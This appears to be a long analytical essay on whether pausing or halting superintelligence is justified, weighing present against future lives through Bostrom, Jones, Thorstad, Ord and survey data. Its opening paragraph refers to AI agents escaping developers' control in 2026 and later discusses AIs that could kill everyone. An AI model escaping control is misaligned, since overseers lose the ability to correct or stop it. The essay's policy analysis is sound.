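Bostrom's advice depends on a burst of safety progress that he assumes but doesn't measure. Developers must also be able to keep a very capable system under control while they study it. If a superintelligence could escape as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, the catastrophe might happen during the pause meant to prevent it. Someone who expects that should want to stop well before such a system is built, even if they care only about people now alive.

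Bostrom worries more about pauses that go wrong. If governments pause too early, the public may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If the rules exempt the military, AI development may move there. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance dangerously fast once it ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he puts current leads at only a few months.

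He thinks an international prohibition like the one MIRI proposes would be riskier. Strict enforcement would stop development everywhere, so the halt might become permanent, and the enforcers might gradually build a worldwide totalitarian system. If enforcement were loose, the least cooperative states would do the most advanced work. He sees more promise in a limited agreement under which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

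Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In a note at the start of the paper's online version, he adds that finding the best timeline overall would require considering important factors that he leaves out. The largest of these is future generations, and in 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake. He has told critics that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, only as one part of a more plausible position.

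### Jones on wealth and longer lives

Before his paper on safety spending, Jones considered in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the source of the figures below, he supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but with a one-time risk of killing everyone.

For wealth alone, people should accept very little risk of extinction. With 10% growth, the largest risk worth taking is 4.9% or 1.9%, at two standard levels of risk aversion. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, these limits would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limits under 10% growth rise to 29.0% and 26.5%. Jones explains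 that longer lives and extinction are measured "in the same units", so gains in lifespan can directly offset the expected loss from extinction.

His limits are lower than Bostrom's mainly because he assumes success would bring smaller benefits and because he discounts the future. If superintelligence only doubled life expectancy, Bostrom's formula without discounting would give a limit of 50%.

Unlike Bostrom's model, Jones's includes people born later. When AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% in one case. But when AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born every year, so doubling lifespans eventually doubles the population. Someone who wants as much total well-being as possible would accept up to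 a 50% risk of extinction for that. So even a person who gives future generations a lot of weight might want AI sooner, if they accept this way of adding up well-being.

Jones is cautious about his numbers. His model treats a certainty that a tenth of the population dies as equally bad as a 10% chance that everyone does. He notes that many people feel the second is worse and might therefore accept less risk. He also says it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be lowered.

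Houlden (2024) summarises and extends Jones's work in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. He argues that people should accept less risk from AI if the economy would also grow without it. In one example, this growth reduces the best length of time to run a dangerous but productive AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also considers a pause to make AI safer before running it, and finds that a six-month pause reduces welfare in most of the cases he examines, though these don't include longer lives.

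People focused on the present can also be less cautious than those focused on the long term, contrary to the usual assumption. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Someone who expects to die in twenty years may have good selfish reasons to hurry, even though humanity as a whole can wait.

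### Would people really live that long?

Even Häggström, who finds Bostrom's paper reckless, agrees that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if someone builds a superintelligence that shares human goals. Bostrom offers little evidence for this beyond the argument that a much better scientist would find much better treatments. He argues that AI just short of AGI wouldn't lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. But trials and manufacturing might also delay treatments developed by a superintelligence.

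In his model, how soon the treatments arrive matters less than whether they work at all. If they arrived 20 years after the launch, the limit of 97% would fall only to about 95%. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of ending ageing, and people otherwise lived as long as they do now, the limit would fall to 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be about 25%.

This argument depends mostly on a small chance of an enormous benefit, as the astronomical-value argument does. People who distrust such reasoning about trillions of future lives have some reason to distrust it about a thousand extra years of their own. The result also depends heavily on discounting. Two fairly ordinary assumptions, a one-in-ten chance of ending ageing and a discount rate of 3%, are enough to turn it against launching now. Under them, an immediate launch is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction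 is below about 7%, and many experts reportedly put that risk at 10%.

### Could medicine advance without superintelligence?

Far fewer people would die during a halt if researchers could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom finds that this could considerably lengthen the best delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI, and fewer of them would die than in ten years at today's death rates.

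He also calculates the best pause if ordinary medicine brought death rates down to those of healthy young adults as soon as AGI became available. If AGI is available immediately, the best pause at a 50% risk rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to nearly 15 if people also discount the future at only 1.5%. At a 95% risk, the same changes lengthen the pause from 6.3 years to about 25 and then 41.

But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main tables assume it won't happen. He has told critics that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Slow progress is a fair reason not to count on a breakthrough, but he models many scenarios for safety research and could have estimated the probability of a medical breakthrough too.

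The answer also depends on what a halt prohibits. A treaty like MIRI's would leave narrow medical AI legal, so people would lose only the discoveries that require superintelligence, though that loss may be large.

### Who would get the treatments?

Bostrom assumes in his models that everyone who survives a successful launch gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, and the others lived as long as they would have anyway, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would still be 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

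Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country, or people involved in the launch, might benefit more than others, but says that the question of who benefits is outside the paper's scope. It matters a good deal to his conclusion about the worst-off, because the poor and the ill have a reason to hurry only if the treatments reach them. If they had to wait decades for treatments that the rich received immediately, giving priority to the worst-off could favour a longer halt.

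A misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Bostrom notes that if some people survived, the acceptable chance of building one would be even higher than his limits on extinction risk. But if survivors were trapped under a regime so cruel that many would rather be dead, the acceptable chance would be lower. His models include neither possibility because they give a failed launch a value of zero.

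### What people want besides more years

Häggström's main complaint is that the models measure people's well-being and mostly ignore their preferences. He imagines asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to a thousand. He doubts that they would say 95%, or 20%, or even 1%, and expects them to swear at whoever asked. One could reply that they haven't thought it through, but Häggström considers it paternalistic to gamble with people's lives on the theory that they are mistaken about what they want. (He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is a separate reason for opposing a launch.)

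Häggström calls Bostrom's decision to set future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer objections to the policy by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when policymakers might act on it. That is a reasonable worry about the paper's influence, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong. A calculation that leaves out future people is the right one for testing whether the case for a halt depends on longtermism.

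The objection about preferences is more damaging, because it applies even if only existing people count. Many parents care more about whether their children grow up than about living extra centuries themselves. Bostrom accepts that a grandmother might want superintelligence launched later for her grandchildren's sake, but answers that her grandchildren might want it launched earlier for her sake. He suggests that these preferences roughly cancel out.

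The two kinds of concern cancel out only if they are equally strong, and Bostrom gives no evidence that they are. Most people expect to outlive their parents but are horrified at the thought of outliving their children. A grandmother who didn't care about anyone not yet born might still refuse a treatment that would give her another thousand years if it had a one-in-five chance of killing her grandchildren. Her grandchildren might well agree that she was right.

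## How much do future people add to the case for a halt?

If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, people now alive have enough reason to halt AI for decades, and counting future people hardly changes that conclusion. If the risk is 10% or less, a long halt would probably harm people now alive more than it helped them, but counting future people can still justify one. How easily it does so depends on how long civilisation is likely to last and what else could destroy it during the halt.

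### Ten trillion lives a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity spread to other stars. The estimate covers only the roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time.

His larger estimate is for people simulated on computers. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might get 10^42 operations a second out of each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. That gives

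10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 people at a time.

If each of them lives for about a century, humanity forfeits 10^38 lives for every century that it delays settling the supercluster. Bostrom converts this into about 10^29 lives a second, though 3 × 10^28 is closer, since a century has about three billion seconds. With biological people the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second. He thinks the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge. Estimates differ widely. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figure for the entire future is 10^14 lives, about as many as would be lost in three seconds of delay on Bostrom's biological estimate.

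Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly, even if each second's delay wastes ten trillion lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could delay the settlement of space by years or decades at most. Such a delay would waste only a tiny part of the future that an existential catastrophe would destroy. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

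Bostrom used "astronomical waste" in his paper's title to mean the loss from spreading into space late. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, writers who now use the phrase to support longtermism usually mean the loss if humanity never spreads into space, or does so badly.

The conclusion doesn't require utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship, character or achievement more than pleasure could also accept it, as long as they think that it is better if more good lives are lived and that a life doesn't count for much less just because it comes later.

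In the same paper, Bostrom gives different advice to people who care only about those already alive. If nobody alive today will live to see humanity settle other stars, extinction would shorten each of their lives by about 40 years. He puts that loss in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing extinction very important but not overriding. But he also thinks everyone should accept at least about a 1% chance that medicine will keep some people now alive living long enough to see it. That chance is a reason for people who hold this view to want technology sooner, an argument he quantified in his 2026 paper.

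### What a year's delay has to achieve

To check the figure of 10 million years, suppose that a good future lasts T years, all equally valuable. Delaying it by a year loses 1/T of its value, and an extra percentage point of safety gains a hundredth of its value. An extra percentage point of safety therefore justifies a delay of up to about T/100 years. If T is a billion, that is 10 million years. The figure is slightly higher if humanity might fail anyway, because a delay loses nothing in the cases where there is no future to postpone.

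If future people count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers existential risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. If only present people count and the risk is 10%, the delay has to lower it by about 0.68 percentage points, nearly seven million times as much.

Almost any safety research would clear such a low bar. But the calculation assumes that later years count as much as earlier ones. If people discount the future at 3% a year, delaying all of it by a year loses 3% of its value, so a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of only four months. At a rate of 0.1%, it is worth a delay of ten years. Bostrom writes that his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but the figure of millions of years holds only if the rate is almost zero. Utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting because they think a person's suffering matters equally whenever they are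 born.

The calculation also assumes that humanity faces no other existential risks while it waits. Shulman and Thornley report Toby Ord's estimates of the existential risk over the next hundred years: about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. Spread evenly, these come to about 0.03 percentage points a year. If a safe superintelligence would end these risks, every year without one exposes the whole future to them.

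This shortens the acceptable delay enormously. When the risk from AI is 10%, reducing it by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 35 years, and eliminating it justifies about 330. To be worthwhile, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. That is still about 24 times easier than the test for present people, down from seven million times.

A longtermist could reply that a world able to halt AI for centuries would probably also be good at preventing pandemics and nuclear wars. That may be true, but governments can become less competent, and if the treaty collapsed along with the states that enforced it, their successors might race to build superintelligence under worse conditions than today's.

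### Adding a risk of nuclear war

Enforcing a halt could make war more likely. Say that a measure cuts the risk of extinction from AI by D percentage points and raises the risk of a full-scale nuclear war by R points, and that such a war would kill 5.5 billion of the 8.2 billion people now alive. Leaving its other costs aside, the measure saves more of them than it kills if

8.2 × D > 5.5 × R, which means R < 1.5 × D.

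Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term potential would ignore any war from which civilisation eventually recovered. Shulman and Thornley give Ord's estimate of the risk of full-scale nuclear war over the next century as about 5%. Since he puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, about 2% of these wars would ruin humanity's prospects for good. The condition becomes

D > 0.02 × R, which means R < 50 × D.

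| Cut in the risk of extinction from AI | Largest acceptable rise in the risk of nuclear war, counting present lives | The same, counting only existential catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.15 points | 5 points |
| 1 point | 1.5 points | 50 points |
| 10 points | 15 points | No limit |
| 50 points | 75 points | No limit |

If a halt would cut the risk from AI by 50 percentage points, concern for people alive today is enough to justify almost any risk of war that a government might realistically run, so counting future people makes little practical difference. It makes a very large difference if the halt would cut the risk by only one point.

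Suppose a plan to enforce a halt would add ten percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. One of the estimates that Shulman and Thornley cite puts the risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year, or about 4% over a decade, so the plan would more than triple it. People who count present lives should reject the plan unless it cuts the risk from AI by at least 6.7 points. Those who count only existential catastrophes should accept it if it cuts that risk by more than 0.2 points. If the cut is between 0.2 and 6.7 points, the decision depends on whether future people count.

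On his own forecast, Yudkowsky's proposal is well above that range. By the same arithmetic, even a nuclear war that was certain to happen would kill fewer people now alive than a risk from AI of more than 67% would in expectation. He thinks the risk is close to 100%, so if a halt would remove most of it, he can justify some risk of a nuclear exchange without counting future people. Someone who makes the same demand but puts the risk from AI at 2% probably has to count them.

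At the bottom of the range, the astronomical-value argument can be harsh. It would support a measure that cut the risk from AI by one percentage point but raised the risk of nuclear war by almost 50 points. Among people now alive, that measure would prevent 82 million expected deaths and cause about 2.7 billion. Voters seem unlikely to accept that for the sake of people who don't exist.

Both limits depend on uncertain numbers. If a war killed three billion people instead of 5.5 billion, the limit on R based on present lives would rise to 2.7 times D. The 2% is even less certain, because the survivors of a war might build superintelligence with less care than we would. If a tenth of nuclear wars permanently ruined humanity's prospects, the limit of 50 times D would fall to 10 times D.

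### What Habryka would change

Advocates of slowing AI seldom explain what they would support if future people didn't count. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, did so there in 2025, in the comments on MIRI's post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). The post encourages people who fear AI to be open about it.

Habryka argued that human extinction is much worse than the deaths of eight billion people, because the future could contain so many more. Another commenter asked why this mattered, since eight billion deaths already seemed to outweigh any lives that AI might save through medicine. Habryka answered that the case for a halt would be much less obvious if future people didn't count. The priority would then be to make the present generation immortal, and building AGI would probably be the best way to do that. If making AGI safe took more than fifty years,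 most people now alive would die before it was ready, so they would have done better to rush ahead as long as the risk of extinction was below about 50%.

He didn't endorse this view, and thinks it unreasonable not to care about future people. He also puts the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone at much more than 50%. Even so, he expected that if he stopped counting future people, he would probably still favour some slowing of AI, but less forcefully. He also expected that, on that view, a number of measures to slow AI would do more harm than good.

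Habryka's figures overstate how much people now alive would lose from a long halt, although the loss would still be large. He relied on a table from ChatGPT that projected about four billion of them would die within thirty years. That would require an average of more than 130 million deaths a year, over twice the present number, and population ageing could explain only part of the difference. At today's rate, about 1.9 billion would die over the same period.

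He had another objection to the present-only view. Suppose people refuse to slow AI unless a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. If they applied this rule consistently, he argued, they would be accepting a 1% chance of death every year and would more likely than not be extinct within a century (about a 63% chance). Another participant replied that once people have built superintelligence and survived, they are unlikely to face many more trades between longer lives and human control of the future. That seems right, unless reaching superintelligence takes a long series of separate gambles.

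The same participant thought that counting only present people would still justify a delay of about ten years before anyone built wildly superhuman AI. During that time, researchers could use controlled AIs about as capable as the best human experts to work on safety and perhaps to reduce deaths from disease. The present-only view would also support heavy spending on safety, but not the kind of long pause that MIRI discusses.

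Another commenter suggested putting the money into research on ageing. He estimated that the AI industry was spending about $200 billion a year on research, while biomedical longevity research received far less than $10 billion. Habryka doubted that the switch would help people live longer, because he thought humanity isn't good at turning money into medical progress on demand.

A person can be very afraid of dying from AI and still rely on future people to justify part of what he wants done about it. Habryka's view of how long and how forceful the slowdown should be depends partly on future people. This evidence comes from two people's remarks in a comment thread, which are no substitute for worked-out positions and can't represent a movement.

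### Counting one more generation

People who reject longtermism usually still think that a child born next year matters. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter distinguished children who will be alive when a catastrophe happens from those it would prevent from being born. About 130 million children are born each year, so a catastrophe ten years from now would kill more than a billion children who don't exist yet. People can object to those deaths without a theory about the distant future.

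Caring about one more generation makes a long halt easier to justify, though not as much as caring about the whole future does. During a thirty-year halt, 1.9 billion of the people alive at the start would die, or 23% of them. If the halt made superintelligence perfectly safe, and superintelligence then practically ended ageing, the halt would be worthwhile, counting only present people, when launching immediately carried a risk of extinction above 23%.

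Now suppose we give equal weight to the roughly 3.9 billion children who would be born during those thirty years, and count it as a loss if an early catastrophe prevents their births. The same 1.9 billion people miss out, but an immediate launch puts 12.1 billion at stake, so the threshold falls to about 16%.

| Who counts | Risk above which a perfectly effective thirty-year halt is worthwhile |
|---|---|
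| People alive when the halt begins | 23% |
| They and the children born during it | 16% |
| Everyone who might ever live, with Ord's estimates of the other dangers | 0.9% |
| Everyone who might ever live, with no other dangers | 0.000003% |

A risk of 10% lies between the second and third rows. At that level, ordinary concern for the next generation doesn't justify a thirty-year halt, but concern for the distant future does if the halt works very well.

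### How long is the future likely to last?

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the premise that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. He argues that people who think this century is very dangerous usually have no good reason to expect later centuries to be safe, and that if the danger persists, civilisation is unlikely to last long enough to produce an enormous number of lives.

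In his simplest model, each century of civilisation has the value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the future is worth

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r)/r.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If they survive, they gain this century's value and then face a future worth as much as the one just calculated:

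v + v × (1 − r)/r = v/r.

The cut is therefore worth

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of civilisation and removing it completely is worth one century, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. When the risk is larger, there is more of it to remove, but the future this protects is proportionally shorter.

Half a century of civilisation is far less than 10^38 lives, but if the world's population stayed at 8.2 billion, it would still amount to 410 billion years of life. People now alive have about 328 billion years left in total, so for them alone, halving a 10% risk of immediate extinction saves about 16 billion of those years. Even in Thorstad's model, then, counting future people makes the benefit about 25 times as large, though only five times as large if the risk were 50% every century.

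The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils". On this view, the danger is high now because people gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it, and if they survive the next century or so, the risk will fall and stay low. The table gives the value of halving a 10% risk this century, measured in centuries of civilisation at its present size.

| Risk per century after the perils end | Perils last one century | Perils last ten centuries |
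|---|---|---|
| 10% (the risk never falls) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 194 |

The reply can restore anything like an astronomical value only if the risk falls by a factor of hundreds or thousands before a catastrophe ends civilisation. Thorstad doubts that it will. Lowering the risk from 10% to 1% a century would be a remarkable achievement, but even if it happened as soon as this century ended, it would make this century's safety work only ten times as valuable.

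Settling other stars might make humanity safer, because one disaster could no longer reach everyone. It would also make later centuries more valuable than this one, which the simple model leaves out. If settlers spread in every direction and the population grew with the cube of the number of centuries, halving a constant 10% risk would be worth about 2,700 centuries like this one. That result assumes the expansion begins at once, but it shows that a constant risk doesn't by itself rule out a very large future.

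The most common reason for expecting the perils to end soon is that a safe superintelligence could guard against engineered pandemics and prevent wars. A longtermist who relies on this reason can't want a permanent halt, because it would leave humanity in the dangerous period and probably forfeit most of the future it was supposed to protect. MIRI's plan to build superintelligence eventually is consistent with this reasoning, but a demand never to build it would need a different argument.

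For some longtermists, the case for a halt also depends on what would follow human extinction. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that killed everyone might go on to build one. If their civilisation were 90% as valuable as ours, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify about one million years of delay instead of 10 million, which would still be a very strong argument. If theirs were just as valuable, a utilitarian who counted every mind equally would lose the astronomical reason for a halt and be left objecting to the deaths of the people alive at the time. Nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious or whether their lives would go well.

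### Which measures need future people?

A LessWrong post, *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, says that how people weigh building AI too slowly against building it badly "depends enormously on how much you care about people who don't exist". This is true of only some measures. The table shows how much of a 1% extinction risk each measure has to remove to be worthwhile. It assumes that safe superintelligence would practically end ageing and remove the other existential dangers, which until then continue at Ord's rates.

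| Measure | If only people now alive count | If everyone who might ever live counts | Does it need future people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of safety research | About a thousandth of the risk | Much less | No |
| A $400 billion safety programme | About 4% of the risk | Much less | No |
| Refuges from which a few people could rebuild civilisation | Not worthwhile, since they save almost nobody | Worthwhile if they make recovery slightly likelier | Yes |
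| A one-year pause | 75% of the risk | 3% of the risk | Almost certainly |
| Enforcement that adds one point to the risk of nuclear war | 67% of the risk, before any cost of delay | 2% of the risk, before any cost of delay | Almost certainly |
| A delay until 2040 | Not worthwhile even if it removes all the risk | 44% of the risk | Yes |
| A thirty-year halt | Not worthwhile even if it removes all the risk | 94% of the risk | Yes, and they may not be enough |
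| An indefinite halt | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile beyond about 32 years, unless the other dangers shrink | Even future people may not justify it |

The spending thresholds use Shulman and Thornley's cautious cost-benefit assumptions. The refuges are their main example of "pure longtermist goods", which do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They think governments should fund these goods to the extent that present people are willing to pay for them. People in a refuge might survive a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but it would probably do little to protect them from a hostile superintelligence.

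The one-year pause is the entry most sensitive to assumptions about medical progress. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, a pause that removed around a quarter of the risk could be worthwhile for them, but a delay until 2040 still would not be.

A person who puts the risk at 1% and wants an indefinite worldwide halt therefore can't be relying on the present-lives argument, unless they expect very little from AI medicine. They can't rely comfortably on the astronomical-value argument either, because after about 32 years the accumulated risk from pandemics and nuclear war would exceed all the risk that the halt could have removed.

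The gap between the two views narrows as the risk from AI rises. If the risk is 50%, a thirty-year halt has to lower it below about 35% to benefit present people, but only below about 49.5% to benefit everyone who might ever live. If the risk is 90%, the two thresholds are about 87% and 89.9%. That difference of three percentage points is much smaller than anybody's uncertainty about how far thirty years of safety research would lower the risk.

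## Are there reasons for a halt that are neither longtermist nor only about present deaths?

There are at least four such reasons. Someone might want to protect children who will be born in the next few years, or think it especially wrong for one generation to end humanity. They might also object to having their life risked without their permission, or fear living under the control of machines. People can hold any of these views without believing that the far future matters more than the present. But none of these views determines how long a halt should last, and the objection about permission also applies to enforcing a halt by war, which would risk people's lives without their permission too.

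### Children born before the catastrophe

Suppose AI kills everyone in 2035. At today's rates of birth and death, there are three ways to count the loss:

| Who counts | Roughly how many |
|---|---|
| People alive both now and in 2035 | 7.6 billion |
| Everyone alive in 2035 | 8.8 billion |
| Everyone alive in 2035, and the children they would have had over the next thirty years | 12.7 billion |

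Bostrom's person-affecting view uses the first count. It leaves out a girl born in 2030, although she would be five when the AI killed her. Most people who say they care only about "people, not hypothetical future generations" probably don't mean to exclude her.

A worldwide halt would change how many people live and whom they meet, so if governments had imposed one in 2026, this particular girl might never have been conceived. If so, on some person-affecting views, the decision not to halt can't have harmed her, because she would otherwise never have existed. But whoever launches the AI in 2035 does harm her, because by then she exists and would otherwise have gone on living.

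Caring about her isn't longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the far future begins about a century after a decision, and she would probably have lived most of her life before then. The same is true of many of the children in the third count. Some of the loss in that count also falls on people already alive, who may badly want children and grandchildren.

The third count can turn into longtermism if it continues through grandchildren and great-grandchildren without end. Suppose someone gives each generation *w* times as much weight as the one before. All the later generations together then count for

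w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w) full generations.

If *w* is 0.5, the whole future after the people now alive counts as much as one generation. If *w* is 0.9, it counts as much as nine, and if *w* is 0.99, as much as ninety-nine. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 10^14 future lives equals about 26,000 generations of 3.9 billion people. A person has to give distant descendants almost exactly the same weight as their own children to reach a total that large.

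Much less concern for future generations than this can justify a long halt. About 1.9 billion people now alive would die during a thirty-year halt. If an immediate launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a successful one would practically end ageing, then even a halt that removed all the risk would be worthwhile only if at least 19 billion lives were at stake. There are 8.2 billion people alive now, and nearly three more generations would make up the difference. Someone who gives each generation three-quarters of the weight of the last would give all future generations combined the weight of three full generations, which is just enough. More than half of that weight falls on the generations of their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren. But at a 1% risk, 190 billion lives would have to be at stake, and concern that fades this quickly would fall far short of justifying the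 halt.

### The generation that ends humanity

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord treats the loss of humanity's future as the main reason to prevent extinction, but he also gives reasons based on the past and on humanity's character. Earlier generations began projects too large for any one generation to finish, such as ending war, building a just world and understanding the universe. They also passed on nearly everything we know. We can't repay them, but we can look after what they left and hand it on. Letting humanity die out would waste their work as well as our own lives.

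Ord borrows part of this from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer. In a passage quoted in For Our Posterity's *Burkean Longtermism*, Burke describes society as a partnership between the living, the dead and people not yet born. A duty to earlier generations isn't a strange idea, since people often feel bound to finish a parent's work or keep a promise to someone who has died, though an obvious objection is that nobody agreed to such a partnership and the dead can't hold us to it.

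Ord's argument from character applies virtue to humanity as a whole. He compares humanity to an adolescent who is gaining power but still immature in many ways. A teenager who risks their life for a thrill shows poor judgement even if they survive, and a species that rushes to build something it can't control might deserve the same criticism.

Both arguments favour waiting more clearly than stopping forever. If humanity is like an adolescent, it is supposed to grow up. Curing disease is one of the oldest projects our ancestors left unfinished, and a permanent ban on superintelligence might mean abandoning that part of the inheritance the ban was meant to protect.

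Ord used these reasons in a reply to Shulman and Thornley, who had argued that longtermism "overshoots" by demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today. He answered that on many moral views, not only longtermist ones, it must be especially bad for a generation to wipe out humanity, and he saw no reason to think all of these views would overshoot. He added that even someone who thinks people matter equally whenever they live can limit what a government may demand. Most of us think people matter equally wherever they were born, and we don't conclude that governments should take nearly everything we own and send it abroad. Ord's own proposals are modest. In his book he suggested raising global spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, which would bring it above spending on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1% of global income.

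Shulman and Thornley replied that they objected only to the argument based on the enormous number of future lives. They accepted that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but said that those arguments give governments little guidance because they don't establish how much a measure has to reduce the risk for each billion dollars it costs.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify a halt this way. At a 10% risk, a perfectly effective thirty-year halt is worthwhile if the end of humanity counts as at least another 11 billion deaths, on top of the 8.2 billion people who would die. At a 20% risk, it only has to count as another 1.3 billion. Burke and Ord don't tell us which number is right, though someone who feels strongly about the end of humanity could easily accept the smaller one.

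Whether this counts as longtermism depends partly on the definition. Ord prefers a broad one and is inclined to call anyone deeply moved by Burke's partnership a longtermist. On the more usual definition, longtermists want to improve the long-term future, and a person can feel a debt to their ancestors without having a view about how many people will live in a million years.

The writer Jonathan Schell gave another reason, which concerns only the living. In work first published in the *New Yorker* in the early 1980s, he argued that our own lives would lose some of their value if we learned that nobody would come after us. According to Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction*, he used the artist as an example. Parfit imagined a case in which everyone lives for a thousand years and has no children. On Schell's view, someone could find this terrible because those thousand years would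 be bleak, without giving any weight to people who never exist. Schell's argument applies less well to an AI that kills everyone suddenly, since nobody would live to feel the loss, but it does apply to people who already expect extinction and have stopped planning for anything beyond it.

### What most people find bad about extinction

Ord says that many moral views find extinction especially bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people do. They asked participants to compare three outcomes, adapted from a thought experiment of Parfit's:

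- no catastrophe;
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population;
- a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone.

Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, 80% of people dying as worse, and 100% dying as worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Participants who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad", since that difference involves far fewer extra deaths than the first but leaves nobody to rebuild.

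In the main study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions. Besides the basic version, they used one about zebras, one in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, and one that reminded people to consider the long-term consequences. In the last version, humanity would go on to enjoy a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way", unless everyone died. They repeated all five with 855 Americans, and gave only the basic and last versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

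| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the victims and tend to forget the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. The American results for sterility fit this less well, because the rise from 19% to 29% was not quite statistically significant.

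The 23% is probably an underestimate of how many people see something bad in extinction beyond the deaths. The first difference is the death of 80% of humanity, and the second is the death of the remaining 20%. A participant who weighs every death equally would choose the second only if they thought the end of humanity, apart from the deaths themselves, was at least as bad as another 60% of the population dying, or nearly five billion deaths. Someone who thought it as bad as three billion deaths would be among the 77% of British participants who didn't find extinction uniquely bad.

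The people devoted to reducing existential risk gave very different answers from the public, even without a reminder. This is some evidence that they are moved by more than present deaths. But the researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and related online groups, only 28 of their answers to the basic version counted, and the question wasn't about AI. The question also can't distinguish longtermists from people who agree with Burke.

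The American and student studies are repeats by the same team. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares one author with them, didn't include the comparison but did cover people's reasons. Between 66% and 70% of its American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad. When shown a list of reasons why it might be bad, Americans most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first is close to Ord's argument from the past. A list may prompt people to endorse reasons they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

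People's priorities also depended heavily on how they were asked. When asked only about extinction, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order, when another sample of Americans ranked eight issues.

Some evidence also suggests that people value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster, the same four researchers report that people preferred a humanity that lasts 300,000 years, with one million people alive at a time, to one that ends sooner. That preference concerns the distant future, but it differs from the wish for as many good lives as possible that the astronomical-value argument relies on.

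### Risking people's lives without asking them

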